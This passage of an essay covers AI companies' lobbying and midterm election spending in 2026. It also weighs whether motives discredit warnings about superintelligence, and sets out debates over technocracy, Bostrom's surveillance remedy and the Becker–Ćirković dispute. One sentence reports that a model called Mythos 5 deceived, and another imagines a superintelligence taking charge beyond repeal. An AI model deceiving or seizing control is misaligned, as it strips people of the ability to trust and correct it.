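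Companies seem to lobby heavily whether or not they voice alarm about superintelligence. Nvidia, whose head has little patience with talk of doom, increased its US lobbying spending from $640,000 in all of 2024 to $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

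The filings list subjects but don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's included children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included copyright, security tests for its best models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Most of these are present-day matters, so the companies were talking to officials about much more than superintelligence. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), said the industry was seeking government support as much as trying to deter regulation.

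Election spending was far larger, and it split the industry.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

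The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. That group's higher success rate doesn't mean much, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the groups. Meta set up its own political fund, partly to resist state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

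The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost the primary in June. One advertisement said that his bill would "crush innovation". It also said that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, a claim that Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found inaccurate. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

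Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. Money from people worried about extreme risk therefore helped to elect Rutinel, an advocate of protection against biased software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm draws attention away from present harms. The group also spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee to defeat a more left-wing challenger in North Carolina, which a sceptic could cite in reply. But Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots, and both groups promote AI in general.

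### Whether alarm or dismissal paid better

Companies and officials who wanted few rules benefited more from dismissing the danger than from warning of it, at least until the midterms. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His administration had spent the previous nine months trying to stop states from regulating AI. Calling the danger a hoax is much more effective against SB 53 than any warning, because it implies that the law is unnecessary. Trump signed the Accord 15 days later, so he was also willing to accept alarm when it produced only voluntary promises.

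Anthropic's warnings about its models brought it attention, but also trouble with the government. In June, after the company had spent months describing how well its models could hack, the government held back two of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy, Infobae reports. Anthropic may still have gained more than it lost, since customers who want a capable model may see the warnings as a reason to buy. Nobody has published a way to separate the warnings' effect on demand from the effect of the product's quality.

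Dismissing talk of superintelligence may bring less advantage from now on. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, in an election that the Democrats won decisively.

### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

Suppose that Anthropic warns of disaster purely to raise money. The disaster is then exactly as likely as it was before Anthropic spoke. A motive affects how much weight to give to somebody's word, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows by how much:

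new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A company that profits from alarm would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time whether the danger was real or not, so its warning should leave the reader at 10 per cent. An independent scientist would do so 90 per cent of the time if the danger was real and 30 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The scientist's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the reader should move to 25 per cent.

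Exposing the company's motive gives readers a reason to ignore its warning, but no reason to lower their estimate below 10 per cent. Motives matter for denials too. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would lose money from strict rules, so his optimism isn't worth much as evidence either.

Witnesses with less to gain are more useful, as is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yudkowsky had no product to sell in 2001, although he ran a charity that needed donations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, reported the deception by Mythos 5 in July 2026, though doing so somewhat damaged its own reputation.

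Conflicts of interest are still a good reason to keep companies from leading the public debate. Even a firm that sincerely fears extinction will tend to prefer precautions that cost it less than they cost its rivals. Lawmakers can believe the firm's warning and still get advice on how to respond from someone else.

### Rule by those who know better

The fear that experts will take over from citizens, which Carrico shared, is much older than AI. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) found the temptation to bypass citizens already present in the Enlightenment. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats of his own species, and many reformers put their hopes in enlightened monarchs because persuading a king was quicker than persuading a nation. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents wouldn't say that multi-party democracy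 was the best existing system.

Hughes's main target was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then steer the world towards that. Yudkowsky wrote of "the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition". Hughes compared this to the Marxist-Leninist claim that the party knows what the workers really want. Anissimov had responded to such worries by arguing that power corrupts humans because they evolved to reward allies and punish enemies, and that people could build an AI without selfish motives.

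Hughes repeated the warning in a 2010 journal article, *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism*. He granted that most transhumanists are liberal democrats, but argued that their belief in government by reason can justify technocratic authoritarianism, meaning rule by experts whom nobody can vote out.

Anissimov's reply fails even if such a machine is possible. Citizens could not check whether it had worked out their wishes correctly, and would have nowhere to appeal if it hadn't. Voters can dismiss a government without proving it wrong, but they would lose that power under a machine that treats disagreement as a misunderstanding.

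Human rulers could also use the danger to claim more power. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. One remedy he considers is making everybody wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI and "freedom officers" would monitor. Grba calls this a restaging of Orwell's *1984*. Bostrom presents it as an extreme option and recognises that a tyrant could abuse such a system, but an official seeking more power could cite the proposal without those reservations.

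Defenders reply that most calls to control AI ask for more democracy. In 2003, Hibbard wanted a public movement and a regulator, and Hughes himself argued that transhumanists could win majorities. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought it "vastly easier to obtain a hundred million dollars" than to achieve global political change. He now campaigns for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and governments would have to negotiate and ratify it.

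Democracies often hand decisions to experts. A drug regulator decides which medicines are safe enough to sell, and few people would want a referendum on each one. The important difference between such arrangements is whether voters can take the power back. A legislature can abolish a licensing agency for AI, but nobody could abolish a superintelligence that had taken charge. Emergency powers are in between, since laws can set an end date but governments often extend it.

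### How far citizens took part

Recent American measures on AI gave the public very different amounts of say.

| Measure | Who decided | What other people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws (December 2025) | The president | Go to court, or wait for an election |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Legislature and governor, drawing on an expert report | Comment on the draft report, lobby, vote |
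| Proposed FTC statement on overriding state laws (July 2026) | Two commissioners | Send written comments |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The president and six companies | Wait for an election |
| Local measures on data centres (November 2026) | Local voters | Vote on the measure itself |

Broadband Breakfast reports that the two FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on a statement that would treat some state laws as overridden, and that the privacy group EPIC said the agency lacked that authority. Anyone can submit written comments, but the process suits organisations with lawyers.

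The order and the FTC's proposal came from an administration that wanted less regulation, so fear of superintelligence can't explain why they bypassed legislatures. The Accord fits Hughes's worry better, because a few powerful people settled the response to an extreme danger among themselves. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has a similar weakness. According to Lau and colleagues, its members plan to consult their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies after an AI system fails, but nobody has announced a comparable role for the public.

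Voters had their largest say in November 2026, when more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the campaigns often gave them little information about the candidates' positions on AI. Leading the Future's advertisement for a Texas candidate didn't mention AI directly, and one for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, promised that she would "never let you down". In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a group backed by a co-founder of OpenAI spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

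Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules. The group can still block a bill with few allies because, as its spokesman points out, regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. On this evidence, campaign money and executive orders have done more to limit the public's influence than talk of an emergency has.

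### Becker and Ćirković

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, argues that Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists" are trying to control humanity's future with fantasies of superintelligence and life in space. He writes that most of the greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that neither more energy nor more intelligence is likely to solve them. He wants strong regulation and much higher taxes on the very rich.

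The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) attacks Becker's book in *The penalty of Adams*, a review accepted by the Journal of Posthuman Studies in March 2026. He argues that nobody insures against vampires, so Becker contradicts himself when he calls superintelligence an impossible fantasy but demands massive regulation to prevent companies from building it.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can consistently want to limit the pollution, the copying of books and the concentration of wealth that come from trying to build it, because a failed attempt can still do harm. Alchemists never made gold, but a town would have had good reason to stop them from tipping mercury into the river. The same person would contradict themselves, however, by supporting rules whose only purpose is to stop a superintelligence or keep it under control, such as a requirement that there be a way to shut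 it down.

Ćirković also rejects the division between social and technological problems. He quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world", and argues that social solutions are part of technology. This argument succeeds by broadening the definition of technology. If a tax law counts as technology, Becker can agree that technology solves problems and still ask who gets to write the tax law.

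Ćirković is more convincing when he says that no future of any kind is possible unless humanity survives. That makes existential risk important, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on it or which risks should come first. He takes supervolcanoes, engineered pandemics and runaway climate change seriously, but calls the belief that advanced AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense". He defends transhumanism and edited a book on catastrophic risks with Bostrom, yet he rejects the fear that Becker's opponents are supposed to share, which makes it harder to treat them as a single movement.

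Both men also question their opponents' motives. Becker says that rich men fund the futurists, and Ćirković answers that Becker took a grant from a billionaire's foundation and wants to stir up jealousy of Silicon Valley. Ćirković himself says that whether superintelligence is possible is an empirical question, and neither man's funding affects the answer.
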